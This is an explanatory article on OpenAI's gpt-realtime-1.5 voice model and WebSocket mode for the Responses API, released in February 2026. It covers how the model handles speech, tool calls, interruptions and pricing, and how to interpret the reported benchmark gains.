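# gpt-realtime-1.5 and WebSocket mode in the Responses API: OpenAI's releases of February 2026

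## What OpenAI released on 23 February 2026

gpt-realtime-1.5 is a speech-to-speech model: it takes in the sound of a person talking and produces spoken audio in reply. WebSocket mode is a way for a developer's program to keep one connection open to OpenAI's text models while an AI agent works through a long task. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released both on 23 February 2026. Neither is a consumer product. They are for developers, who build phone agents, coding assistants and other software on top of OpenAI's models and pay according to use.

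OpenAI's *Changelog*, which records changes to its developer platform, has two entries for 23 February 2026. The first covers gpt-realtime-1.5, released in the Realtime API for live speech, and a companion model, gpt-audio-1.5, released in the older Chat Completions API. The second covers WebSocket mode for the Responses API, which developers use to build agents. Developers could use either the voice model or WebSocket mode without the other.

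The companion model, gpt-audio-1.5, also accepts and returns audio, but it is for recordings and single exchanges, while a live conversation would need the Realtime API. OpenAI's sample code for gpt-audio-1.5 loads a finished sound file, sends the whole file with the question "What is in this recording?" and waits for the answer. This approach suits a developer who wants to add sound to an existing text chat application.

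In OpenAI's internal tests, gpt-realtime-1.5 showed gains of roughly 10% in transcribing numbers and letters, 5% in logical audio tasks and 7% in following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships API upgrades targeting voice reliability and agent speed for developers*. OpenAI said WebSocket mode speeds up complex agents with many tool calls by 20 to 40%. The voice model costs the same as its predecessor, gpt-realtime, according to the launch thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*.

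### APIs and tokens

An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. The developer's program, called the client, sends a request over the internet to OpenAI's servers, which run the model and send back its output. The developer never holds a copy of the model. People who talk to a phone agent or type into a coding tool usually don't see the API.

Models read and write in tokens. A text token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains how this works for text. Software converts the prompt into a sequence of integers, each pointing to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new integers, which the software converts back into text. Because the model produces tokens one at a time, an application can show the start of an answer while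 the model is still producing the rest.

Audio tokens work on the same principle, with each token standing for a short stretch of sound whose length can be estimated from OpenAI's early prices. *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) lists audio input at $100 per million tokens, or about 6 cents per minute of speech, which works out to about 600 tokens per minute, or ten per second. Audio output was $200 per million tokens, or about 24 cents per minute, which implies about twenty tokens per second.

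OpenAI also bills by the token. *GPT-Realtime-1.5*, OpenAI's reference page for the model, lists audio at $32 per million input tokens and $64 per million output tokens, and text at $4 and $16.

### What the Realtime API and the Responses API are for

The Realtime API is for spoken conversation, where a pause of a second or two can make a caller wonder whether the line is dead. Before it existed, developers built voice assistants by joining one model that transcribed speech, a second that wrote a reply, and a third that read the reply aloud. OpenAI said this often lost emotion, emphasis and accent, and added a noticeable delay. The Realtime API streams audio in both directions through one model and handles interruptions. It can also connect to other software, so a voice assistant can place an order or look up a customer's record during the call.

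The Responses API is OpenAI's general interface for text models and agents. Its launch announcement, *New tools for building agents* (2025), defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". OpenAI designed the API around tools, and at launch it came with web search, search through a developer's own files, and "computer use", in which the model generates mouse and keyboard actions for the developer's program to carry out. OpenAI recommended the Responses API for new work but kept Chat Completions, then still its most widely adopted interface, for developers who did not need built-in tools.

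### Tool calls and the agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce output. It has no access to today's weather, a company's order database or the files on someone's laptop. Tool calls provide this access. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains them with a question about the weather in Paris.

1. The developer's program sends the model the question, plus a description of a function that takes a location and returns the current weather.
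2. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run that function with "Paris" as the location.
3. The developer's program runs the function and gets a result, say 25 degrees.
4. The program makes a second request to the model, which now includes the result.
5. The model writes the answer for the user, or makes another tool call if it needs more.

It is the developer's program that runs the function in step 3, and this has a cost. One question about the weather took two trips to OpenAI's servers, with a wait for the function in the middle. (Some built-in tools, web search among them, run on OpenAI's side and spare the developer the extra trip.)

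An agent repeats this in a cycle called the agent loop, which Bolin describes as it works in Codex. The agent program builds a prompt from the user's request and its own instructions and sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

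In *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, OpenAI's engineering account of WebSocket mode, Yu and Nathan (2026) describe a user asking Codex to fix a bug. Codex searches the code for relevant files, reads them, makes edits and runs tests, which takes dozens of exchanges with the Responses API. A delay in each exchange that would be too small to notice in a chat can add up to minutes of waiting.

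### HTTP requests and WebSockets

Until February 2026 those exchanges were all HTTP requests. HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The client sends a request, the server sends a response, and the exchange is over. The response can arrive in pieces, and Codex received the model's output as a stream. But the client cannot add anything to a request after sending it, so when a tool finished running, Codex had to send the result in a new request.

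The client also has to tell the server what came before each new request. In January 2026, Bolin reported that Codex did this by sending the entire conversation every time, and acknowledged that the total data sent therefore grew with the square of the conversation's length. Suppose the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each of 20 tool calls adds 1,000. The client then makes 21 requests, the last 30,000 tokens long, and sends 420,000 tokens in all, of which only about 30,000 are new.

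The Decoder wrote that the full context had previously gone out with every request, which was true of Codex, though the older interface did not strictly require it. The Responses API already let a client refer to an earlier response by an identifier instead of repeating the history. Codex did not use the identifier, mainly because OpenAI would have had to store the data behind it. That would have conflicted with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement for customers who do not want OpenAI to keep their data.

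A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both client and server can send messages over it. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) sets out the standard, with chat programs, games and stock tickers in mind. Such applications had previously polled the server repeatedly for updates and sent the user's messages as separate HTTP requests. Each client message carried an HTTP header, and the server had to maintain several connections per client. Using one connection for traffic in both directions is simpler.

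The connection begins with a handshake. The client sends an ordinary HTTP request that contains a header proposing an upgrade to WebSocket and a key, which is an arbitrary value. The server replies with status code 101, "Switching Protocols", and a second value computed from the key, which proves that it received the handshake and understands the protocol. From then on either side can send messages without waiting for the other. Either side can end the connection by sending a closing message, which the other side answers. Fette and Melnikov made the handshake a valid HTTP request so that WebSocket traffic could share the web's existing ports, proxies and other infrastructure.

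In the agent loop, the client connects once and keeps the connection open while the tools run. After each tool call, it sends only the new input and the identifier of the previous response, according to OpenAI's guide to the feature, *WebSocket Mode*. The guide recommends the mode for work with many round trips between model and tools, such as coding. An application that sends one question and shows one answer has little repeated work to avoid.

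On 23 February 2026, OpenAI released the voice model gpt-realtime-1.5 and introduced WebSockets to the Responses API, where the traffic is mostly text, code and tool results. The two releases were unrelated, and the new WebSocket mode did not change how programs connect to gpt-realtime-1.5. The Realtime API had used a persistent WebSocket since its launch in October 2024, because live audio needs a channel that carries sound both ways at once.

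### From the 2024 beta to the February releases

OpenAI released the Realtime API as a public beta on 1 October 2024. The API ran on a version of GPT-4o, then the company's main model, and offered six preset voices. OpenAI capped even its largest customers at about 100 simultaneous sessions and dropped the limit in February 2025. In December 2024, it added a second way to connect, WebRTC, a technology for live audio and video that browsers already support.

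The Responses API followed on 11 March 2025. OpenAI said it combined the simplicity of Chat Completions with the tool use of a third interface, the Assistants API, which OpenAI planned to retire in 2026. On the same day, OpenAI released a software kit for coordinating several agents. For the next eleven months, programs used the Responses API through HTTP requests.

The Realtime API left beta on 28 August 2025, when OpenAI also released gpt-realtime, the direct predecessor of the February model. OpenAI priced gpt-realtime 20% below the preview model (*Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents*, 2025). The API could now connect to the ordinary telephone network, accept images during a conversation, and use outside tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which offer tools in a standard form. The telephone connection mattered most for call centres.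 In October 2025 OpenAI added a smaller, cheaper model, gpt-realtime-mini. The February release did not include a new version of it, and one developer in *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API* complained that the full-size model was too expensive for applications in daily use.

OpenAI began an effort to speed up the Responses API around November 2025, and WebSocket mode grew out of it. Yu and Nathan explain that as models produced tokens faster, the time OpenAI's servers spent checking and preparing each request became more noticeable. Their team spent two months building WebSocket mode and first gave it to a few startups that make coding agents. OpenAI launched it generally on 23 February. In the OpenAI forum thread *Websockets for Responses API*, a developer noticed the feature in version 2.22.0 of the company's Python library and expected it to shorten the wait for a model's first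 token.

OpenAI's changelog is better evidence for the launch date of WebSocket mode than later coverage, some of which gives the impression that the mode arrived in the spring. Yu and Nathan's account appeared on 22 April 2026, two months after the launch, and does not mention the launch date. It does treat the launch as past, since it describes how Codex had by then moved most of its Responses API traffic to WebSocket mode. In May, InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces Websocket-Based Execution Mode to Reduce Latency in Agentic Workflows* (2026) drew on that account and presented the mode as new. InfoQ also counts Codex among the partners in the early trial, whereas Yu and Nathan mention only startups at that stage and place Codex's move after the launch.

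## How gpt-realtime-1.5 listens, speaks and calls tools

To start a conversation with gpt-realtime-1.5, a developer's program opens a session through the Realtime API. A session can last up to 60 minutes. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* describes the messages that the program and OpenAI's servers exchange during a session. For example, a customer might call a shop's phone line and say, "Cancel order B7D-419."

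By then the shop's program has sent its settings, which include written instructions for the model, a choice of voice and a list of functions the model may call. One function, here named cancel_order, takes an order number and cancels the order. The program can change most settings during the call, but not the voice once the model has spoken.

### How the caller's voice reaches OpenAI

Developers can connect by WebRTC, WebSocket or SIP (Session Initiation Protocol), a standard for phone calls over the internet. WebRTC suits web pages and apps, because the browser captures sound from the microphone and handles most of the audio work. OpenAI recommends it for playing sound on a user's device, since it works better on an unreliable network. A WebSocket suits a developer's own server that already has the audio. The program then has to cut the audio into chunks, encode each one as text, and send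 them over the same channel as its control messages.

The shop in the example would use SIP. In the setup described in OpenAI's *Realtime API with SIP*, the shop buys a phone number from a provider such as Twilio, which converts each call into internet traffic and forwards it to OpenAI. OpenAI then alerts the shop's server with a webhook, an automatic HTTP request that reports an event. The shop's program either rejects the call or accepts it and specifies the model, instructions and tools. The program can also open a WebSocket to the same session to follow the call and send commands while the audio travels over SIP. The program can transfer the customer to a human or hang up.

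### From speech to a cancelled order

The customer's audio collects in a buffer on OpenAI's server, where voice activity detection (VAD) detects when the customer has finished speaking, by default from a period of silence. In the sample settings in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a turn ends after 500 milliseconds without speech. A shorter wait gives quicker replies but cuts off more people who are only pausing. Developers can also raise the volume needed to trigger VAD, which may help on a noisy line.

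Silence-based detection can cut customers off while they read out an order number. A customer may read "B7D" from a receipt and need a second to find the rest. That is twice the 500-millisecond limit, so the model would start responding to an incomplete number. OpenAI also offers semantic VAD, in which a classifier uses the speaker's words to estimate whether they have finished. The server waits longer after a trailing "umm" than after a definite statement, and developers can set the maximum wait. This should help with hesitant callers, though "cancel order B7D" could still be classified as a complete request. Developers can avoid the problem by turning VAD off and having users hold down a button while they speak.

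Once VAD ends the turn, the server adds the audio to the conversation and starts a response. OpenAI's guide to costs gives a rate of ten audio tokens per second, so a three-second request is about 30 tokens. The model processes them together with the instructions, the function descriptions and everything earlier in the call.

The model then responds with a tool call containing the name cancel_order, the argument "B7D-419" and an identifier for the call. It writes the order number directly from the audio, without an intermediate transcript. If it mistakes the B for a P, the shop's program receives the wrong number. OpenAI also lists gpt-realtime-1.5 as lacking structured outputs, a feature that makes a model's output follow a set format. The program should therefore check that the argument looks like an order number and that the order belongs to the caller. Asking the customer to confirm the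 order first is safer still, and OpenAI's sample instructions for a voice session include confirming understanding before acting.

The shop's program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation with the same identifier, and requests another response. The model reads the conversation again, including the result, and this time produces speech telling the customer that the order is cancelled. The server sends the speech in small pieces, so playback can begin before the model has finished the sentence.

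One short command has therefore taken two responses, or three if the model asked for confirmation. The model rereads the whole conversation for each response, which greatly affects the price.

### What happens when the caller interrupts

If the customer interrupts the model's reply to correct a number they gave, VAD detects the new speech. The server cancels the response in progress and starts a new one when the customer stops speaking.

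The harder part is handling speech that the model has already produced. OpenAI's servers generate audio faster than it plays, so when a caller interrupts, there is usually some they haven't heard yet. A developer in the forum thread *Realtime API Details (Costs, Usage, etc.)* tested this with an earlier model by asking it to count to 100 and then saying "stop". The developer had heard 1 to 5, but the server had already sent 1 to 38. The developer assumed that OpenAI charges for all generated speech, even if no one hears it.

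If the unheard numbers stayed in the conversation, the model would continue as though the caller had heard them. A caller who asked "What was that last thing?" could get an answer about a sentence that never reached them. To prevent this, the API can remove the unplayed speech, a step OpenAI calls truncation. Over WebRTC and SIP, OpenAI's server tracks how much audio has played and truncates the rest automatically. Over a WebSocket, the developer's program controls playback, so it has to stop the audio and tell the server how many milliseconds the caller heard, or the unplayed speech stays in the conversation.

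Truncation also leaves the developer without a transcript of the half-sentence the caller heard, because the API can't match the text of the model's speech to the sound precisely enough to cut both at the same word.

An interruption does not undo work the shop's program has already done. If the program cancelled the order before the customer interrupted, the order stays cancelled unless the developer has also supplied a function that restores it.

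### Comparison with a chained pipeline

The shop could instead build the agent as a chained pipeline, or cascade, of a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes that mode's responses as slow and stilted. OpenAI's two main arguments for a single model are that it shortens delays and has access to the caller's tone of voice, but outside research only partly supports them.

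In the simplest kind of chain, each stage waits for the one before it, so the delays add up and the reply can begin long after a person would have answered, as *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) explains. But the stages can overlap, with the synthesiser starting on the first words while the text model is still writing. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports about 755 milliseconds to the first sound from an overlapping chain, compared with about 702 for Alibaba's speech-to-speech model, Qwen3-Omni. Few callers would notice the difference. The text model was the least predictable stage, taking between 278 and 784 milliseconds to produce its first token through cloud services.

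Those measurements show that a well-built chain doesn't have to be slow, but not how fast gpt-realtime-1.5 is. Delays on OpenAI's side have also changed since February. OpenAI's *New Realtime models on the API*, published with its July 2026 models, reports that better caching cut p95 latency, the delay that only one response in twenty exceeds, by at least 25% across the company's Realtime voice models.

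A transcript of "cancel order B7D-419" contains the words needed to cancel the order, but it doesn't show whether the customer is cheerful or furious. A speech-to-speech model has access to the sound, and *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) lists preserving such information as an advantage of the design. It is less clear whether models use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two models that take in speech and write text, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with chains built around the same underlying text models. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its chain. Information about how people spoke was present inside the models but had little effect on their answers, and the chains did better in background noise. The paper attributes this to training, so a model trained differently, such as OpenAI's, might make better use of tone.

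A chain is easier to inspect. If the shop cancels the wrong order, the developer can read the text that the recogniser passed to the text model. That text shows whether the recogniser got the order number wrong or the text model mishandled a correct one, and the developer can replace only the faulty part. Developers can't observe or tune the internal stages of a speech-to-speech model, as *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) notes. With gpt-realtime-1.5 they have the recording and the tool call, but no record of how the model got from one to the other.

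That control requires more engineering, because developers have to coordinate the stages of a chain, including what each one does when the caller pauses or interrupts.

### Why the transcript can differ from what the model acted on

The Realtime API can supply a transcript of the caller's words, but the transcript doesn't record how gpt-realtime-1.5 interpreted them. A separate speech recognition model, such as gpt-4o-transcribe, produces it from the same audio, and it may arrive before or after the voice model's reply. OpenAI's reference documentation describes the transcript as a "rough guide" that may diverge from the voice model's interpretation.

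OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) describes an insurance call in which the transcript read "I had otoo accident", but the voice model correctly replied about an auto accident. The model can also mishear something the transcript gets right. For example, the transcript might show B7D-419 while the model asks the program to cancel P7D-419. A developer can check the tool call to see which order the model tried to cancel.

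This arrangement confused people at the launch. In *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*, one developer asked how transcription could be 10% more accurate when the session still used gpt-4o-transcribe. Another explained that gpt-4o-transcribe only produces the text record, while gpt-realtime-1.5 handles the conversation. The reported gain is in the voice model, so upgrading to it might put the right order number in more tool calls but would not improve the transcripts from gpt-4o-transcribe.

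Developers can also have the voice model write a transcript. The program sends a second request in the same session, asks for text only, and keeps the result out of the conversation. The voice model can draw on the rest of the call, such as a name that the customer gave earlier. In OpenAI's examples, written for the older gpt-realtime, this method cost three to five times as much as separate transcription when the request covered only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it covered the whole conversation. One developer in the launch thread who tried it with gpt-realtime-1.5 reported that text output was broken.

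OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-4o-transcribe on 26 February 2027. One of the recommended replacements, gpt-transcribe, is also a separate model, so the mismatch will remain.

### Limits and prices

gpt-realtime-1.5 has a context window of 32,000 tokens, which is the most it can handle in one response, counting both input and output. It can produce up to 4,096 tokens per response. At twenty tokens per second of speech, that allows a little under three and a half minutes of talking, and less in practice because the output also includes text. The model accepts images but not video. Its training knowledge ends on 30 September 2024, so anything about a particular customer or order has to come from the instructions or a tool.

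The window applies to each response separately, which also caused confusion in the launch thread. One developer had logged about 111,000 tokens in a single session and wondered how that fit into a 32,000-token window. The session total can exceed the window because it counts the conversation again for each response.

Reserving room for output leaves about 28,000 tokens for input. A call in which customer and model each speak half the time adds around 900 audio tokens per minute. With instructions of about 20,000 tokens, the length the same developer described, the window would fill after at most nine minutes of speech. The server would then start dropping the oldest messages, and the model would lose access to an order number that the customer gave at the start of the call.

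Text input costs $4 per million tokens, image input $5 and audio input $32. OpenAI charges much less for cached input, meaning tokens at the start of a conversation that match what the model read for an earlier response. Cached text and cached audio both cost $0.40 per million tokens. Caching is automatic, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee it. Because the instructions and function descriptions come first, a developer who edits them during a call loses the discount on everything after the change.

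### What a 111-second call cost

The developer's log is detailed enough to work out a bill. The call lasted 111 seconds and involved 19 responses.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text input, not cached | 17,842 | $4.00 | $0.071 |
| Text input, cached | 89,344 | $0.40 | $0.036 |
| Audio input, not cached | 2,231 | $32.00 | $0.071 |
| Audio input, cached | 768 | $0.40 | less than $0.001 |
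| Text output | 554 | $16.00 | $0.009 |
| Audio output | 1,072 | $64.00 | $0.069 |
| Total | 111,811 | | $0.256 |

That is about 26 cents, or 14 cents a minute. OpenAI bills separately for the transcript. At the gpt-4o-transcribe rates in OpenAI's 2025 guide, the 174 audio tokens and 63 text tokens in the log would have added less than a fifth of a cent.

The model's output made up only about a third of the cost, while input accounted for nearly 18 cents. The customer spoke for about 17 seconds (174 tokens sent to the transcription model) and the model for about 54 seconds (1,072 audio output tokens). These add up to 1,246 audio tokens, which matches a running count in the log. The bill includes 2,999 audio input tokens because the model had to process earlier speech, including its own, again for later responses.

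Text input follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The 107,186 text input tokens average about 5,600 per response, presumably mostly instructions and function descriptions. If the call contained about 6,000 tokens of text, processing it once would have cost 2.4 cents. Processing the customer's speech once would have cost about half a cent, and the output cost just under 8 cents, for a total of about 11 cents. The remaining 15 cents, more than half of the bill, paid for processing the same material again. Without caching, the whole call would have cost about 60 cents.

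This log covers only one call, and it doesn't match everything the developer wrote. Instructions of 20,000 tokens would have produced 380,000 input tokens over 19 responses, more than three times the logged total, so this call must have used shorter instructions. A call with the longer instructions would have cost considerably more. The cost also depends on the number of responses. The log shows 19 responses but only seven transcribed customer turns, and tool calls may explain part of the difference.

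Developers can save money by shortening the instructions, deleting old messages, replacing them with a summary, or setting a limit below the full context window. Frequent trimming reduces the savings because each cut changes the start of the conversation and loses the cache discount. OpenAI therefore suggests cutting more than necessary each time, for instance down to 80% of the limit, so that the next cut comes later. All of these methods give the model less of the conversation to work from.

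### Full-duplex conversation and GPT-Live-1

gpt-realtime-1.5 takes turns with the caller, however well a developer tunes VAD. It responds when the server marks the caller's turn as over, and stops if the caller speaks again. In human conversation, a listener says "mhm" without meaning to take over, and can tell a pause for thought from the end of a sentence. A turn-based system may treat the "mhm" as an interruption and the pause as a cue to reply.

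Full-duplex models listen while they speak. OpenAI introduced its own, GPT-Live-1, in ChatGPT in July 2026, and its changelog dates the API release to 10 September. GPT-Live-1 processes incoming sound continuously and decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. If the shop's customer stopped after "B7D" to look for the rest of the number, the model could stay quiet. It could also keep talking if the customer said "mhm" during its reply.

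gpt-realtime-1.5 conducts the conversation and chooses the tool calls itself. With GPT-Live-1, a separate text model, which the developer picks, does the harder reasoning and the tool calls. The request to cancel the order would go to the text model, which would call cancel_order while GPT-Live-1 kept talking to the customer. The design is something of a compromise between a single speech model and a chain, because one model still handles all the sound.

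OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. GPT-Realtime-2.1 is a turn-based model released in July 2026, after gpt-realtime-1.5. Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems because it gave them more time to think. Both results come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and a test of full-duplex behaviour favours a full-duplex model. Still, one would expect a model to handle pauses better when it doesn't have to treat half a second of silence as the end of a turn.

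GPT-Live-1 is also priced differently. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists $0.05 per minute, billed by the second, plus the normal price of the text model and any tools. Repeating the conversation no longer adds to the voice charge, but the shop now pays for silence, such as five cents for the minute a customer spends looking for a receipt. With gpt-realtime-1.5, VAD keeps that silence out of the token count. OpenAI has since added a standby rate for WebRTC sessions in which the model is paused.

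At $0.05 per minute, the voice part of the 111-second call would have cost about 9 cents. If the separate text model had received as much text as gpt-realtime-1.5 did, with the same share cached, the small GPT-6 Luna would have added less than a cent at September 2026 prices, and the larger GPT-6 Sol about 5 cents. These figures exclude output and any charge for writing to the cache. The total would be around 10 to 15 cents, compared with 26 cents for gpt-realtime-1.5.

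## What the reported gains in transcription, reasoning and instruction following mean

The launch thread, *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*, lists three gains that OpenAI reports over gpt-realtime: 10.23% in alphanumeric transcription (spoken codes such as the order number B7D-419), 7% in instruction following, and 5% on Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning with spoken questions.

The thread names only one test, Big Bench Audio, and doesn't give either model's score on any of the three measures, the number of examples, the languages, or whether the recordings had background noise. Microsoft began offering the model on its cloud service a day later. *New Azure Open AI models bring fast, expressive, and real‑time AI experiences* (Moneypenny, 2026) attributes the same three numbers to OpenAI's evaluations without adding those details. Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio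 models now on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) repeats the numbers. Both articles rely on the same OpenAI measurements, so they add no independent evidence.

OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-realtime in August 2025, when it published scores on named tests of reasoning, instruction following and tool calling. But for strings of letters and digits, it said only that internal evaluations showed better accuracy in languages including Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and French. It gave no score to serve as a baseline for the 10.23% gain.

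### What a 10.23% gain could mean

Suppose gpt-realtime got 60 out of every 100 order numbers right. If "+10.23%" means percentage points, gpt-realtime-1.5 gets about 70 right. If it means the score rose by 10.23% of its old value, the new model gets about 66 right. If it means errors fell by 10.23%, from 40 to about 36, the new model gets about 64 right. The table shows the same calculation for higher starting scores.

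| Assumed score of gpt-realtime | New score if the gain is in percentage points | New score if the gain is relative to the old score | New score if errors fell by 10.23% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 70.2% | 66.1% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 82.0% |
| 89% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 90.1% |

The difference matters most to a developer whose system already works fairly well. If it transcribes 89% of order numbers correctly, a gain of 10.23 percentage points would nearly eliminate the errors, while a 10.23% cut in errors would still leave about one in ten order numbers wrong.

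OpenAI's other announcements suggest that when it reports a gain as a percentage, it usually means percentage points. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes the next model, GPT-Realtime-2, as scoring 15.2% higher than gpt-realtime-1.5 on Big Bench Audio. The scores were 96.6% and 81.4%, which is a difference of 15.2 points but a relative gain of 18.7%. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that an update to the smaller gpt-realtime-mini improved tool calling by 12.9 percentage points, which OpenAI's *New Audio Model Snapshots in the Realtime-API* rounds to 13%.

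However, the same two announcements differ on instruction following. Salama gives a gain of 18.6 points and the forum announcement gives 22%. The 22% can't be the same gain relative to the old score, because the old score would then have been about 84.5% and the new one about 103%. OpenAI may have used a different test or divided by the new score. The 10.23% is therefore most likely a gain in percentage points, though this isn't certain. If that reading is right, gpt-realtime scored at most 89.77%, since the new score can't exceed 100%.

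The two decimal places also suggest more precision than the test may have had. If OpenAI had tested each model on 300 separate codes and the scores were around 60% and 70%, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 8 percentage points either way. With 3,000 codes it would be about 2.4.

### Accuracy per character and per code

It is also unclear whether OpenAI counted correct characters or correct strings. A model that gets five of the six letters and digits in B7D-419 right scores 83% by character, but the shop's program still receives the wrong order number.

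An accuracy gain of one percentage point per character can make a large difference to callers, because every character in a code has to be right. If errors are independent, a model with 98% accuracy per character gets a ten-character code right 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power), and a model with 99% accuracy gets it right 90% of the time. For a 17-character vehicle identification number, the same improvement raises accuracy from 71% to 84%.

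Raising accuracy on whole ten-character codes from 60% to 70.2% would require raising per-character accuracy from about 95.0% to 96.5%. If OpenAI instead counted characters and meant percentage points, gpt-realtime would have got at most 89.77% of characters right, and so at most about a third of ten-character codes. That would be poor for a model OpenAI had promoted for customer support, so it seems more likely that OpenAI counted whole strings or reported a relative gain.

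Real errors cluster in calls with a bad line or an accent the model handles poorly, so they are not independent. In an extreme case, a model could get every character wrong in one call out of fifty and every character right in the rest, scoring 98% both per character and per code. A developer therefore needs to measure accuracy on whole codes directly.

The mix of codes in the test matters as well. Some strings are much harder than others:

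- The names of B and D differ only in a brief opening consonant, which noise can easily cover. P, T and V cause the same trouble.
- "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in stress and in the final sound, and a model that confuses them turns 15 into 50.
- A caller who says "B7D, sorry, B7T" wants the program to receive B7T. A word-for-word transcript would contain both.
- "Double four" means 44. The words may count as correct in a transcription test, but an order system needs the digits.

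Two developers in the launch thread reported that gpt-realtime-1.5 was more accurate on letters and digits, and one found that it also took callers' corrections into account more easily. Neither developer gave figures.

It is also unclear which output OpenAI scored. The transcript in a Realtime API session comes from a separate model, so a test of gpt-realtime-1.5 itself would have to use its spoken reply, its text output or its tool calls, which can differ. Brückner (2026), in *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, describes tests by Parloa, a company that builds voice agents, mainly of OpenAI's later GPT-Live-1. Parloa found that the model repeated codes back less accurately than it captured them. In Brückner's example, the model passes the booking reference AB7K42 correctly to the airline's software but reads it back to the caller as AB7K4.

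In some of Parloa's tests, simpler instructions made the model less accurate at repeating information back, by as much as 40 percentage points. A developer with a poor prompt could therefore lose far more accuracy than the new model adds. Parloa also ran parts of its test twice with identical inputs and settings. The overall scores stayed about the same, but around 20% of the items switched between right and wrong. Brückner included "GPT-Realtime" for comparison without specifying the version, so none of these results can be attributed to gpt-realtime-1.5.

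In Parloa's tests, GPT-Live-1 was competitive with dedicated speech recognisers on codes in English but trailed them by roughly 9 to 21 points in German. In smaller tests in Spanish, French and Japanese, it trailed the best of them by 11 to 18 points. OpenAI's 10.23% could come from English alone or from an average over several languages, which could hide similar differences.

One team in the launch thread found that accuracy in its automated tests fell by 10% when it tried gpt-realtime-1.5 in Japanese, though it thought prompt changes would probably fix this. AI Productivity reports that in a comparison by the data company Scale AI, gpt-realtime-1.5 defaulted to English on about 20% of non-English prompts. Developers working in Hebrew and Japanese asked in the thread whether OpenAI had included their languages in its evaluation.

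### The 7% gain in instruction following

For a voice agent, instruction following includes reading a legal disclaimer word for word or keeping to a rule set at the start of the call. OpenAI had published one instruction-following score for gpt-realtime, 30.5% on an audio version of MultiChallenge, up from 20.6% for its predecessor. MultiChallenge consists of long conversations in which the model has to combine instructions with what the user said earlier, and it is difficult for leading models. OpenAI made the audio version by converting written questions to speech.

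If the 7% gain was on this test, gpt-realtime-1.5 scored about 37.5% (reading 7% as percentage points) or 32.6% (reading it as relative to the old score). Either way it would have failed most of the questions, but the test is deliberately hard, and the failure rate on ordinary calls should be much lower. OpenAI may have used a different test, since Neowin attributes the figure to internal evaluations and Salama's December post also used internal tests for instruction following. If so, neither the starting score nor the test's difficulty is public.

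Scale AI's own test, Audio MultiChallenge, uses recordings of people speaking, with hesitations, interruptions and background noise. It judges only the model's final turn in each conversation, against a list of specific requirements. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that gpt-realtime-1.5 scored 36.7% on the part about retaining instructions and GPT-Realtime-2 scored 70.8%. These scores put gpt-realtime-1.5 far behind its successor, but they don't show whether it made the claimed 7% gain over gpt-realtime. Comparing the 36.7% with OpenAI's 30.5% would be misleading because the tests differ.

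Gains measured with OpenAI's prompts may also not carry over to a developer's own prompts. A team in the launch thread found that gpt-realtime-1.5 described its actions to callers more than gpt-realtime had, so the team rewrote its prompt to specify when the model should do this.

### The 5% gain on Big Bench Audio

More is known about the reasoning figure, because Big Bench Audio is a public test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, created it from written questions in an older test, Big Bench Hard. *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes 1,000 recorded questions in 23 synthetic voices, with 250 in each of four categories. The categories are judging whether an argument is logically valid, following directions, counting objects, and working out who is telling the truth from a chain of statements about liars.

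Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* gives an example of the directions task. The speaker takes ten steps, turns around, takes four steps and then six more, and turns around again. The model is asked whether the speaker is back at the starting point. The correct answer is yes, since four and six make ten. The model answers aloud, a speech recogniser transcribes the answer, and a language model compares it with the official answer. In the original set-up, Artificial Analysis averaged the results of three runs.

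Three of the four categories have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got every counting question wrong would still score about 37.5%. The test also doesn't measure how precisely a model captures names or codes. The grader's instructions allow misspelled names, such as "Lida" for "Leda", but a similar error in an order number would make it unusable.

Artificial Analysis designed the test to measure how much worse models reason in speech than in text. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly in text, but its speech-to-speech version got 66%. When the question was in text and only the answer was spoken, the score was 74%, so both listening and speaking contributed to the drop. A chained pipeline built around GPT-4o scored only slightly lower than GPT-4o did in text.

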